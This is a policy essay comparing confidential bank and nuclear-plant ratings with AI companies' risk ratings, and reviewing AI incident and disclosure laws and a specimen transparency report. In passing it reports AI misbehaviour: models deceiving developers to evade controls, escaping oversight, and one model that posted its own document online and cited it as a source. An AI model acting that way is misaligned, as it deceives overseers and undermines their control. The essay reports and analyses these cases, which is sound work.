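Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. In the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to its review of the failure, the central bank explained that it was releasing normally confidential material because the events were exceptional. The review includes SVB's ratings:

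| Date | Management | Liquidity | Market risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ratings, March 2017 to May 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| August 2022 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Planned in November 2022, never issued | | | 3 | |

SVB failed because it ran short of cash, yet examiners had given it the best possible grade for liquidity until August 2022 and a satisfactory one after that. Its overall rating of 3 kept it out of the FDIC's count of problem banks, so anyone who relied on that count got no warning.

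The examiners had found serious weaknesses well before they changed the grades. According to the Federal Reserve, a new team of supervisors considered lowering the governance grade in the autumn of 2021, after an examination found poor planning for a cash shortage. An earlier team had judged SVB satisfactory only months before, and the new supervisors decided they needed more evidence. They postponed the rating, examined the bank's governance in early 2022 and issued the lower grades on 17 August. Staff later said they felt that the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* adds that SVB's strong profits made the weaknesses seem less pressing.

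Action after the downgrade was also slow. The new governance grade meant supervisors would normally take informal enforcement action through a written agreement with the bank, but the agreement was still a draft when SVB failed almost seven months later. Supervisors decided on 1 November to lower the grade for market risk. Two weeks later, in a letter to SVB's chief executive, *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), the Federal Reserve postponed the new ratings until the first quarter of 2023. SVB failed before they arrived. It had 31 open supervisory findings at the end of 2022, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

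In the review's cover letter, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers and directors first, but acknowledged that its own supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington grades the regional reserve banks on their supervision. For 2022, it rated the San Francisco reserve bank, which supervised SVB, "Strong" for its work on large banks.

Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB. The FDIC had considered the bank's overall condition satisfactory from 2018 to 2021, despite repeated warnings about liquidity and management, JD Supra reports.

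Publishing SVB's ratings might not have saved the bank. Until August 2022 they would have reassured depositors. A published rating of 3 after that could have pushed the managers to act, or started the run seven months earlier. But because the ratings were secret, shareholders, journalists and most politicians could not ask why the agreement was taking so long.

In May 2026, regulators proposed revising the scale. Examiners would generally give management a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it had resulted in material financial risk, according to Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026). The proposed rule would have made it harder for supervisors to justify downgrading SVB for poor governance, because they still thought its finances were satisfactory. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, defended the change as a shift towards the risks that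 affect a bank's financial condition, ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) reports. Banks wanted further changes, including a possible end to separate management grades, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*.

The FFIEC (2026), the council of regulators that maintains the scale, announced the final version on 4 December. Individual regulators still have to adopt it. The final version keeps all six components and the emphasis on material risks, so a later fall in the number of problem banks could come partly from the new definitions. But anyone could read the proposal and had three months to object, whereas OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on changes to OpenAI's scale.

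### Confidential ratings of nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO describes its methods in a section of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, published in May 2026. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants visits each plant and compares it with the industry's standards of excellence. The team watches operators deal with simulated emergencies, gives the plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5, and reports the results to the utility's chief executive.

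Members must not distribute INPO's reports outside their own organisations or use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO also asks them to keep its documents out of lawsuits.

INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies on private pressure. If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive can approach the member's chief executive and then its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend its membership. Utilities that belong to the industry's shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have also told INPO to give the insurer its evaluation reports, so a bad report can affect whether a plant gets cover. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities supported INPO because an accident at one plant would hurt them all.

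Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* shows that this pressure could help to remove a utility's top executives, but only after the regulator had acted in public. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management in private for years, with little result. After the shutdown it took its case to the utility's board, and the top executives soon left.

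INPO's independence is also open to doubt. Utility chief executives sit on its board, though Jeff Place, an INPO executive, argues in an interview by Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that they expect INPO to be demanding. Devanney, a critic of the institute, writes that the big utilities control it. Yet he complains that it cares too much about safety and too little about cost, the opposite of what one would expect from a watchdog controlled by its industry.

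Outsiders get only occasional totals from INPO. Place said just under 70 per cent of its stations were in the category that needs the least attention, but he did not name the other stations.

The public can't see a plant's INPO score, but for most purposes it can use the NRC's findings instead. Since 2000 the NRC has published inspection findings and performance indicators for each named plant, in four colours from green (very low safety significance) to red (high). It withholds details of security weaknesses, which could help an attacker. The NRC checks whether plants meet federal requirements, while INPO compares them with higher standards.

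INPO reports that the industry's performance has reached historic highs, with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more reliable safety systems. Confidentiality may have helped by encouraging plant operators to be frank. But the same plants were under public inspection, so their improvement is not evidence that confidential ratings alone would have been enough.

### AI ratings and the conditions for secrecy

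The secrecy in these industries is easier to defend because an outside body assigns or checks the rating and has the right to see the evidence, and because a bad rating can have consequences that the company doesn't control.

| | Bank ratings | INPO's ratings | OpenAI's risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government examiners | An industry institute, with staff from other plants | OpenAI |
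| Access to evidence | By law | As a condition of membership | By contract, for evaluators that OpenAI has agreed to admit |
| After a bad rating | Enforcement action | Pressure from peers, the board and the insurer | Safeguards under OpenAI's own rules |

SVB's conduct shows why someone outside should check the evidence. In April 2022, when the bank's model showed more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits. This lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk. An AI company faces a similar temptation, because it could lower a model's risk rating by changing how it runs a test instead of improving the model's safeguards. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this to avoid a High or Critical rating, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it did.

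OpenAI's outside evaluators provide some outside oversight, since they may see unreleased models and training data. But their access depends on terms that OpenAI accepted, whereas a bank can't negotiate whether examiners may read its loan files.

OpenAI also decides the consequences, and under its framework no examiner can overrule its chief executive. With Astra, however, OpenAI published its doubts after several days of tests, while SVB's supervisors took about nine months to turn theirs into a lower grade.

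AI companies might prefer INPO's model to a government examiner, but it would be harder to copy. Utilities traditionally served separate areas and lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one could learn valuable secrets at another. Like the utilities, they share an interest in preventing a disaster at any one company, since it could bring strict rules for all. It is uncertain whether that interest would outweigh their rivalry.

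AI companies are already more open than banks in one respect, because they usually publish a model's rating when they release the model. The three conditions matter for the information they withhold, such as a later change to the rating or the rating of a model that only their own staff use. A company has a much better case for keeping this information private if it lets an examiner see it.

Even all three conditions together may not be enough. SVB's outside examiners had legal access and strong powers but still acted too late. The Federal Reserve did at least publish the examination reports and an account of its own mistakes within seven weeks of the bank's failure. By contrast, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI asked a court to keep the killer's chat logs sealed, and the judge refused almost ten months after the attack.

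### Whether a bad AI rating could cause a run

The argument about runs mostly fails for AI. Each withdrawal leaves a bank with less cash, so announcing a weakness can make it worse. If customers leave a chatbot because of a bad rating, the model doesn't become more dangerous. The company loses revenue and might eventually cut its safety staff, but any bad news could have that effect.

People who act on an AI rating can also make others safer, whereas a depositor who withdraws money from a bank leaves less for everyone else. If a hospital learns that a model can break into well-protected networks, it can repair its own systems. Those repairs take nothing away from other hospitals and may protect the records they share.

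The argument for confidentiality is stronger when a model already in use needs a higher rating but its extra safeguards are not ready, because attackers could exploit the news. The 2009 stress tests are a precedent for a short delay in publishing the rating, since regulators announced banks' shortfalls when the money to fill them was already available.

Protecting candour is a better reason for secrecy, but it covers only some of the documents. Companies have good grounds to keep internal memos confidential, because an engineer who expects to see a memo in the press may leave out the most worrying result. This reason does not cover the rating itself, which is a single word that staff already know the company will publish if the model is released.

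## What laws and outside checks would bring out

No AI-specific law requires a company to publish how many users it bans for misuse. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, but the suspension figures OpenAI publishes under it also count warnings. AI laws do require a company to publish its assessment of a powerful model's worst risks when it releases the model, but the company can usually keep later changes to the model's risk rating private.

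Three American states have passed such laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is still a bill.

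| Law | Number of bans | Changed rating | Who is told, and how soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | Only with a new or substantially modified model | The public at release; the state within 15 days of an incident | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | No, unless the state adds a rule | As in California, unless the state adds a rule | The public at release; the state within 72 hours of an incident | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
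| SB 315, Illinois | No | As in California, and possibly through a yearly audit | The public at release and within 30 days of an audit report; the state within 72 hours of an incident | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | No | Yes, but mainly to the regulator | The EU's AI Office, at release and in later updates; within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
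| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | No | Probably if raised, possibly if lowered | The Secretary of Commerce, within 7 days | $2 million per violation per day |

### Why a ban is not an incident

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. A company must report four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
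- a "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm;
- the company loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

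OpenAI's bans of users who asked about poisons or biological weapons would not meet this definition. Even if one of those users had poisoned a whole family, the case would almost certainly not have met it. The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as information about many poisons probably is.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified either, because the killer had eight victims, far fewer than 50, and advice about guns is not on the list. All three laws require companies to tell the police or another authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death, but only when a critical safety incident poses that risk. A user planning a shooting is not in itself such an incident, so most police referrals remain the company's choice.

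A high threshold for individual reports makes sense because Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and no state office could read a report on each one. But none of the three legislatures asked for the total number of banned accounts, though they could have.

Incident reports also go to officials, and all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. The California Legislature explained that the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Each state will instead produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the early totals could well be zero, and readers would learn nothing from them about ordinary misuse.

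### Ratings at release and afterwards

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases such a model. It must also describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this information in a system card.

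The rule addresses the late and missing cards of 2025. The amount of computing power used determines whether a model is a frontier model, so a company could no longer skip the report simply by declaring that its model was not one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Outsiders still depend on the company to tell them how much computing power it used.

Under SB 53, a company must publish a new report after release only if it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the model. Its safety framework must explain how it decides which versions count. If a company retests an unchanged model and lowers its biological rating from High to below High, it does not have to publish a new report, even though the lower rating may allow it to remove some safeguards. The Wall Street Journal claimed that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating this way, and SB 53 would not clearly have required OpenAI to announce the change.

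Other parts of SB 53 could indirectly push a company to disclose a changed rating. The law bars companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company raised a model's rating internally but kept repeating the lower one in public, the attorney general would have a strong case. It is less clear whether leaving an old system card online counts as making a statement, and the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

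A large developer must also follow its own framework or risk a penalty. This partly addresses the complaint by Coggins and colleagues that nothing guaranteed OpenAI would follow its Preparedness Framework. The company still writes the framework and can change it, but must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. California therefore requires a company to announce a change to its rating scale, but not a change to an existing model's rating.

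Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that only its own staff use. The state could learn of a higher rating for an unreleased model this way, but the summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The changes that removed this provision also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

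The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. Judging by figures in the Russian report on Anthropic's stock-market documents, the company's revenue was about $33 billion in nine months, or roughly $5 million an hour, so it would take in $1 million in about 12 minutes. The embarrassment of being sued by the state would probably deter it more.

The laws in all three states improve on OpenAI's own rules, which let it redact a system card without marking the redactions. Under these laws, a company that redacts a required document must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe and justify what it left out, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

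### What New York and Illinois add

New York could fill both gaps most easily. The New York State Senate's text of the law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A dated log of rating changes would fit that power well. A count of bans over biological and chemical weapons might fit too, but a count of all misuse bans would be harder to defend, because the law is about catastrophic risk and most bans are unrelated to it.

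Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A July 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly described yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but California's final law has none. New York also dropped the audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

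The Illinois General Assembly's rules require a large developer to hire an auditor each year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read the files on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

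The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework. If staff lowered a model's rating without the tests the framework requires, the auditor should report it. If they followed the procedure, the auditor would have no deviation to report, and the new rating might never be made public. An auditor would also have no reason to count banned accounts unless the framework covered them. Illinois could bring rating changes to light by asking auditors to list every rating that changed during the year.

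### The European rules

The EU's definition of an incident is much broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes one person's death or serious harm to someone's health, if the AI directly or indirectly led to it. The code of practice gives a company ten days to make its first report to the AI Office after it learns that its model was involved in a death. If a user in France poisoned a relative with ChatGPT's help, OpenAI could have to report it, whereas the American state laws would not require a report. An attempt would not count as a serious incident if ChatGPT refused to help and OpenAI banned the user.

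The EU rules also do more to reveal changed ratings. A company that follows the code gives the AI Office a report on each of its riskiest models at release. Through the code's six-monthly reviews of the most capable models, which OpenAI has accepted, the AI Office should learn of an unannounced change of rating within about half a year. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

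The Commission has been able to fine companies under these rules since August 2026. For a company with Anthropic's reported revenue, 3 per cent of nine months' sales would be about $1 billion, or a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A fine can punish a company for misleading the regulator, but it doesn't require the AI Office to share what it has learned.

### The proposed federal incident law

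Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. The United States had no clear, formal way to learn when something went wrong with an advanced model, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Unlike the state laws, his bill would make companies report dangerous capabilities even if nobody had used them.

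The bill would cover many increases in a model's rating. A company would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. OpenAI's finding about Astra on 6 August 2026 would probably have qualified. OpenAI published that finding the next day, but the bill would also require companies to report such findings to the government when they chose not to publish them.

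The bill is less clear about whether a company must report a lowered rating, because it has found less danger. But the bill requires further reports when important new information emerges about something already reported. If a company had reported a model as dangerous in August and decided in October that it wasn't, the October decision could count as such information. The Secretary could remove the doubt by saying so in the regulations.

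The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also covers some near misses. Suppose a chatbot gives someone workable help with a biological weapon, and nothing happens only because the person lacks the skill or never meant to use it. The company would have to report the case if the likely harm posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. Some of the exchanges behind OpenAI's bans might have met this test, though a recipe for poisoning one person probably would not.

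In return, companies would get strong protection. The government could not release the reports under freedom of information law, and plaintiffs could not use them in court against the company that filed them. Governments could use them to respond to a danger, but not to regulate or take action against the company, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments and plaintiffs could still use evidence from other sources. As with the pilots' waiver, the aim is to make people less afraid to report.

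Total secrecy is harder to justify, because Congress could keep individual reports secret and still publish how many there were. The bill would require the Secretary to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about a report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if it showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. But it does not require a public total, not even yearly anonymised figures like those the states will produce.

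The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor, a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and no amendments. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. If a new Congress passed the bill, the Commerce Department would still have 180 days to decide which models the law covered.

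### Whether Washington will override the states

Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that says federal rules override some state laws that conflict with them.

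None of these cancels the three state laws. An executive order can direct lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but a judge would still have to strike it down. In early December 2026, companies therefore had to comply with SB 53 and prepare for the New York and Illinois laws.

Congress could override the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of those laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, proposed on 19 November making the federal rules a minimum, so that stronger state laws would survive. She had not yet released the full text.

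The proposal now faces a different Congress, since Democrats won both houses in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect many investigations of technology companies but find it unclear what AI legislation will follow. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, state governors of both parties have asked Congress to let them keep their authority over consumers, workers and children, and would leave national and international risks to Washington. Under that division, changes to risk ratings would probably be a federal matter, while account bans for fraud or for threats against a local school could remain a state one.

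Even a temporary pause on state rules could do harm. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year clause in the federal proposal. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. If the clause stopped New York from adding a rating log, Congress would need to require one to avoid a gap.

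### Checks that don't depend on a new reporting law

Companies have also promised to disclose some things themselves, and outsiders can find out others.

| Check | Number of bans | Changed rating | Who is told, and how soon | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misbehaviour reports | No | No, though a report might help explain one | The public; two cases from May came out in September | None of its own |
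| Embedded evaluators | No | Possibly | The evaluators first, then the public if the terms allow | Set by contract |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Unlikely | Possibly | No legal duty to tell the public | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Unlikely | If the change broke the law or created a catastrophic danger | State or federal authorities, whenever an employee comes forward | Court action if the company retaliates |
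| Published outside tests | No | Only indirectly | The public; 33 days after the first findings in SecureBio's case | None |

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI promised to report misbehaviour by its models more systematically and published six new cases. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), its new reporting framework covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems, from development to public use. In one case, a model put its own document on the internet and then cited it as a source.

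OpenAI's framework covers what models do on their own, so it excludes nearly everything that leads to an account ban. For example, it excludes a model giving a user a poison recipe on request, because the model has not escaped human control. But its reporting threshold is much better than the one in the state laws, because OpenAI will disclose an incident even if it happened only once and harmed nobody. The company could apply the same standard to misuse by publishing an anonymised description of each incident in which its chatbot gave seriously dangerous help, though it would have to leave out the wording that got past the safeguards.

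Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company are better placed to notice a changed rating. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to allow this arrangement, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Under OpenAI's November agreements, an evaluator might see that staff had given a model a different rating from the one in its system card. The public would learn of the difference only if the agreement's terms allowed it.

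The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for an outside auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Illinois audit is a much stronger check because the auditor has a legal right to see the evidence and must report certain things. The accord covers some of the same companies at least a year earlier, so it could still be useful if they let their auditors publish.

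Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. California's new rules for AI developers protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a serious danger or that the company has breached SB 53. If the company punishes them, it must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done so without the report. Illinois has similar rules, but the final New York law has none.

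These rules would not protect an employee who told a newspaper how many users OpenAI had banned. The law does not require OpenAI to publish that number, so withholding it is not a violation the employee could report, and the rules do not cover reports to journalists. A reviewer who handles threats of violence might not count as a covered employee. Someone who knew that the company had lowered a rating in breach of its own framework would have a much stronger claim to protection, as long as they went to the authorities. The rules therefore protect disclosures about ratings more than disclosures about bans, but California and Illinois keep the resulting reports out of their public-records systems.

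Outside tests can reach the public without a leak. SecureBio, the group that had earlier tested GPT-5, also examined GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually precise dates:

- 26 October: SecureBio gets access to the model.
- 30 October: it sends OpenAI its first findings.
- 6 November: OpenAI supplies updated versions.
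- 13 November: SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI.
- 17 November: OpenAI releases the model.
- 2 December: SecureBio publishes a summary and links to the full report.

SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its outer filters off, rarely refused one class of dangerous requests that earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with every safeguard on had refused them throughout. The outer filters would therefore have protected ordinary users, but the model's own refusals were an important backup in case someone got past the filters.

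This is a good example of delayed publication. OpenAI had the findings within four days of giving access and fixed the problem a week later, before the public could use the model. Readers learned about it after the fix, when the news would no longer help an attacker. Publishing only a rating would have hidden the episode, because a model can have the same dangerous knowledge and the same rating whether or not it refuses to share that knowledge.

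SecureBio's results can also help outsiders judge a changed rating. The group found mixed changes in biological ability, with no clear jump. If OpenAI later announced a much lower biological rating for the same model, critics could ask what evidence outweighed those results. But SecureBio could not detect a rating change that OpenAI made privately, and it needed OpenAI's permission to test versions without safeguards.

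### A specimen half-yearly report

A company could answer both questions in a report of a few pages. The figures below are for an invented chatbot company and cover January to June 2027. "Delayed" means the company publishes the item once a stated reason for waiting no longer applies. "Confidential" means only an auditor, the police or a regulator sees it.

| Item | Specimen entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
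| Active users | 40 million a month on average | Public |
| Accounts banned | 500,000, belonging to about 410,000 people | Public |
| Main reason for the ban | Unsupported location or resale, 380,000; fraud and spam, 90,000; child sexual abuse material, 12,000; cyberattacks, 9,600; violence, 3,000; chemical and biological requests, 400; other, 5,000 | Public |
| Severity of the 3,400 bans over violence, chemistry and biology | Chatbot gave no dangerous help, 3,150; gave some, but nobody is known to have been hurt, 248; someone was hurt, 2 | Public |
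| The 248 exchanges with dangerous help | Full text and the weakness behind each | Confidential |
| The two cases in which someone was hurt | A short account of each | Delayed until the police agree |
| Temporary pauses | 60,000, not included in the bans | Public |
| Appeals and reversals | 20,000 appeals, 1,500 reversals | Public |
| Random check of bans that nobody appealed | 20 wrongful bans in a sample of 1,000 | Public |
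| Cases reviewed for a police referral | 9,000 | Public |
| Police referrals | 240: North America, 150; Europe, 60; elsewhere, 30 | Public |
| Names and case files | Held by the company; referred cases also go to the police | Confidential |
| Rating lowered | Model A, biology, from High to below High on 12 March, after a new laboratory study; filters unchanged | Public |
| Rating raised | Model B, cybersecurity, from below High to High on 3 May | Delayed until 14 May, when the safeguards were ready; regulator told on 3 May |
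| Rating reviewed | Model C, biology, still High on 1 June | Public |
| Auditor's statement | Ban totals match the company's records; one missing rating change added | Public |
| Auditor's working papers | Records and interviews behind the statement | Confidential |

More than three-quarters of the 500,000 bans in the headline figure were for location or resale and had nothing to do with dangerous requests. The most worrying figure is the 250 cases in which the chatbot gave dangerous help, or about six for every million users.

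Checking a sample of the bans that nobody appealed gives a reasonable estimate of wrongful bans. If 2 per cent of the sample were wrong, the same share of the other 480,000 bans would be about 9,600, with a sampling error of about 4,000 either way. Adding the 1,500 reversals would bring the total to about 11,100. Anthropic's published figures give only a range too wide to be much use.

With the referral figures, readers could better judge why referrals had risen, which they could not do from OpenAI's "over 200". The invented company referred about 2.7 per cent of the cases it reviewed. If referrals and cases both doubled in the next half-year, the company had probably examined more people. If only referrals doubled, it had probably loosened its test or received more serious cases.

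The company should publish rating changes as soon as it is safe, without waiting for the half-yearly report. Each change could go on the model's page, and the report could list them all. The auditor would compare this list with the company's internal decisions, which would make it much harder to leave out an embarrassing change.

A regulator could require some of this without entirely new powers. New York's office could consider requiring the rating log under the RAISE Act, unless Congress blocked it, and the Illinois audit could be extended to cover the log. Requiring the ban totals would probably take a new law. OpenAI could include most of the public items in its first Community Safety Report without waiting for a new law.

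### Would companies change their behaviour to improve the figures?

If companies had to publish how many accounts they ban and how many cases they refer to the police, they might change their decisions to improve the figures. A company worried about bad press could ban fewer people or replace bans with temporary pauses. One that wanted to look vigilant could close thousands of harmless accounts or send the police weak cases. Regulators therefore should not set targets for bans or referrals, or rank companies by them.

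Publishing pauses separately would expose the simplest trick. An auditor could catch others by rereading a random sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed. Suppose the invented company dismissed 100,000 flags over violence and banned 3,000 people. The auditor rereads 1,000 of the dismissed flags and finds five that should have led to a ban, which suggests about 500 missed cases in all. Next time, the company bans only 1,500 people, but the auditor finds 20 mistakes in a sample of the same size, which suggests about 2,000 missed cases. The estimated total of misuse is still about 3,500 cases, so the fall in bans looks like weaker enforcement.

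The company could still evade this check by making its software less sensitive, so that fewer conversations reached a reviewer. To detect this, the auditor could open test accounts and send the same set of suspicious messages every six months. If the software flagged 90 of 100 in one period and 60 in the next, the company would have to explain the drop. The auditor also wouldn't need to read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

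A duty to publish changed ratings could also discourage companies from retesting their models. A fixed timetable, like the six-monthly one in the EU's code, would reduce this problem, and the dates in the log would show which companies had missed a review. But a timetable wouldn't ensure that staff ran difficult tests, so the auditor would need to check what testing they did.

### Would the details help attackers?

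The public items in the specimen contain nothing about how the filters work or which wording got past them. Someone planning an attack would learn that the company banned 400 people over chemical and biological requests, but not how it found them.

A raised rating is more sensitive, which is why the company in the specimen waits 11 days to announce Model B's. The delay should have a limit, perhaps 30 days, after which the company would need a regulator's permission to keep waiting. Otherwise it could postpone the announcement for months by claiming that the safeguards still needed work.

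Attackers could also learn from changes in the severity figures. If the number of people who got dangerous help rose sharply, some might conclude that the latest model was easier to fool. The risk is small, because people who try to get round chatbots' filters already share what works. A company that saw such a rise should also fix the model before the half-yearly report comes out.

### Would small companies bear the cost?

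The state laws already exempt small companies from most of the work. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish their risk assessments, write a framework or, in Illinois, pay for an audit. New York also charges large developers the cost of running its new office. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model, which should not take much staff time.

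The industry's main worry is that states' rules will differ. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. His argument is persuasive for conflicting laws on age checks, which were among his examples. It is weaker for the frontier laws, because New York and Illinois copied many of California's definitions. The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also doesn't show what publishing a table of bans every six months would cost.

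For ban counts, though, the number of users would be a better threshold than computing power or revenue. A popular chatbot can run on another company's model, so its owner may have millions of users to police without ever having trained a frontier model. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users to decide which services face its strictest rules. A service with 45 million monthly users could publish the full report. One with a million could publish its total bans, appeals and reversals once a year, and a start-up with a few thousand could be exempt.

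The exemption would leave a gap, because someone banned from ChatGPT could move to a small service that publishes nothing. Requiring every start-up to count its bans would help little, since the smallest services may have nobody looking for misuse. But small services that run on a large company's model could be covered through that company. OpenAI and Anthropic can already see misuse on their business customers' accounts, and could list the resulting bans separately in their own reports.
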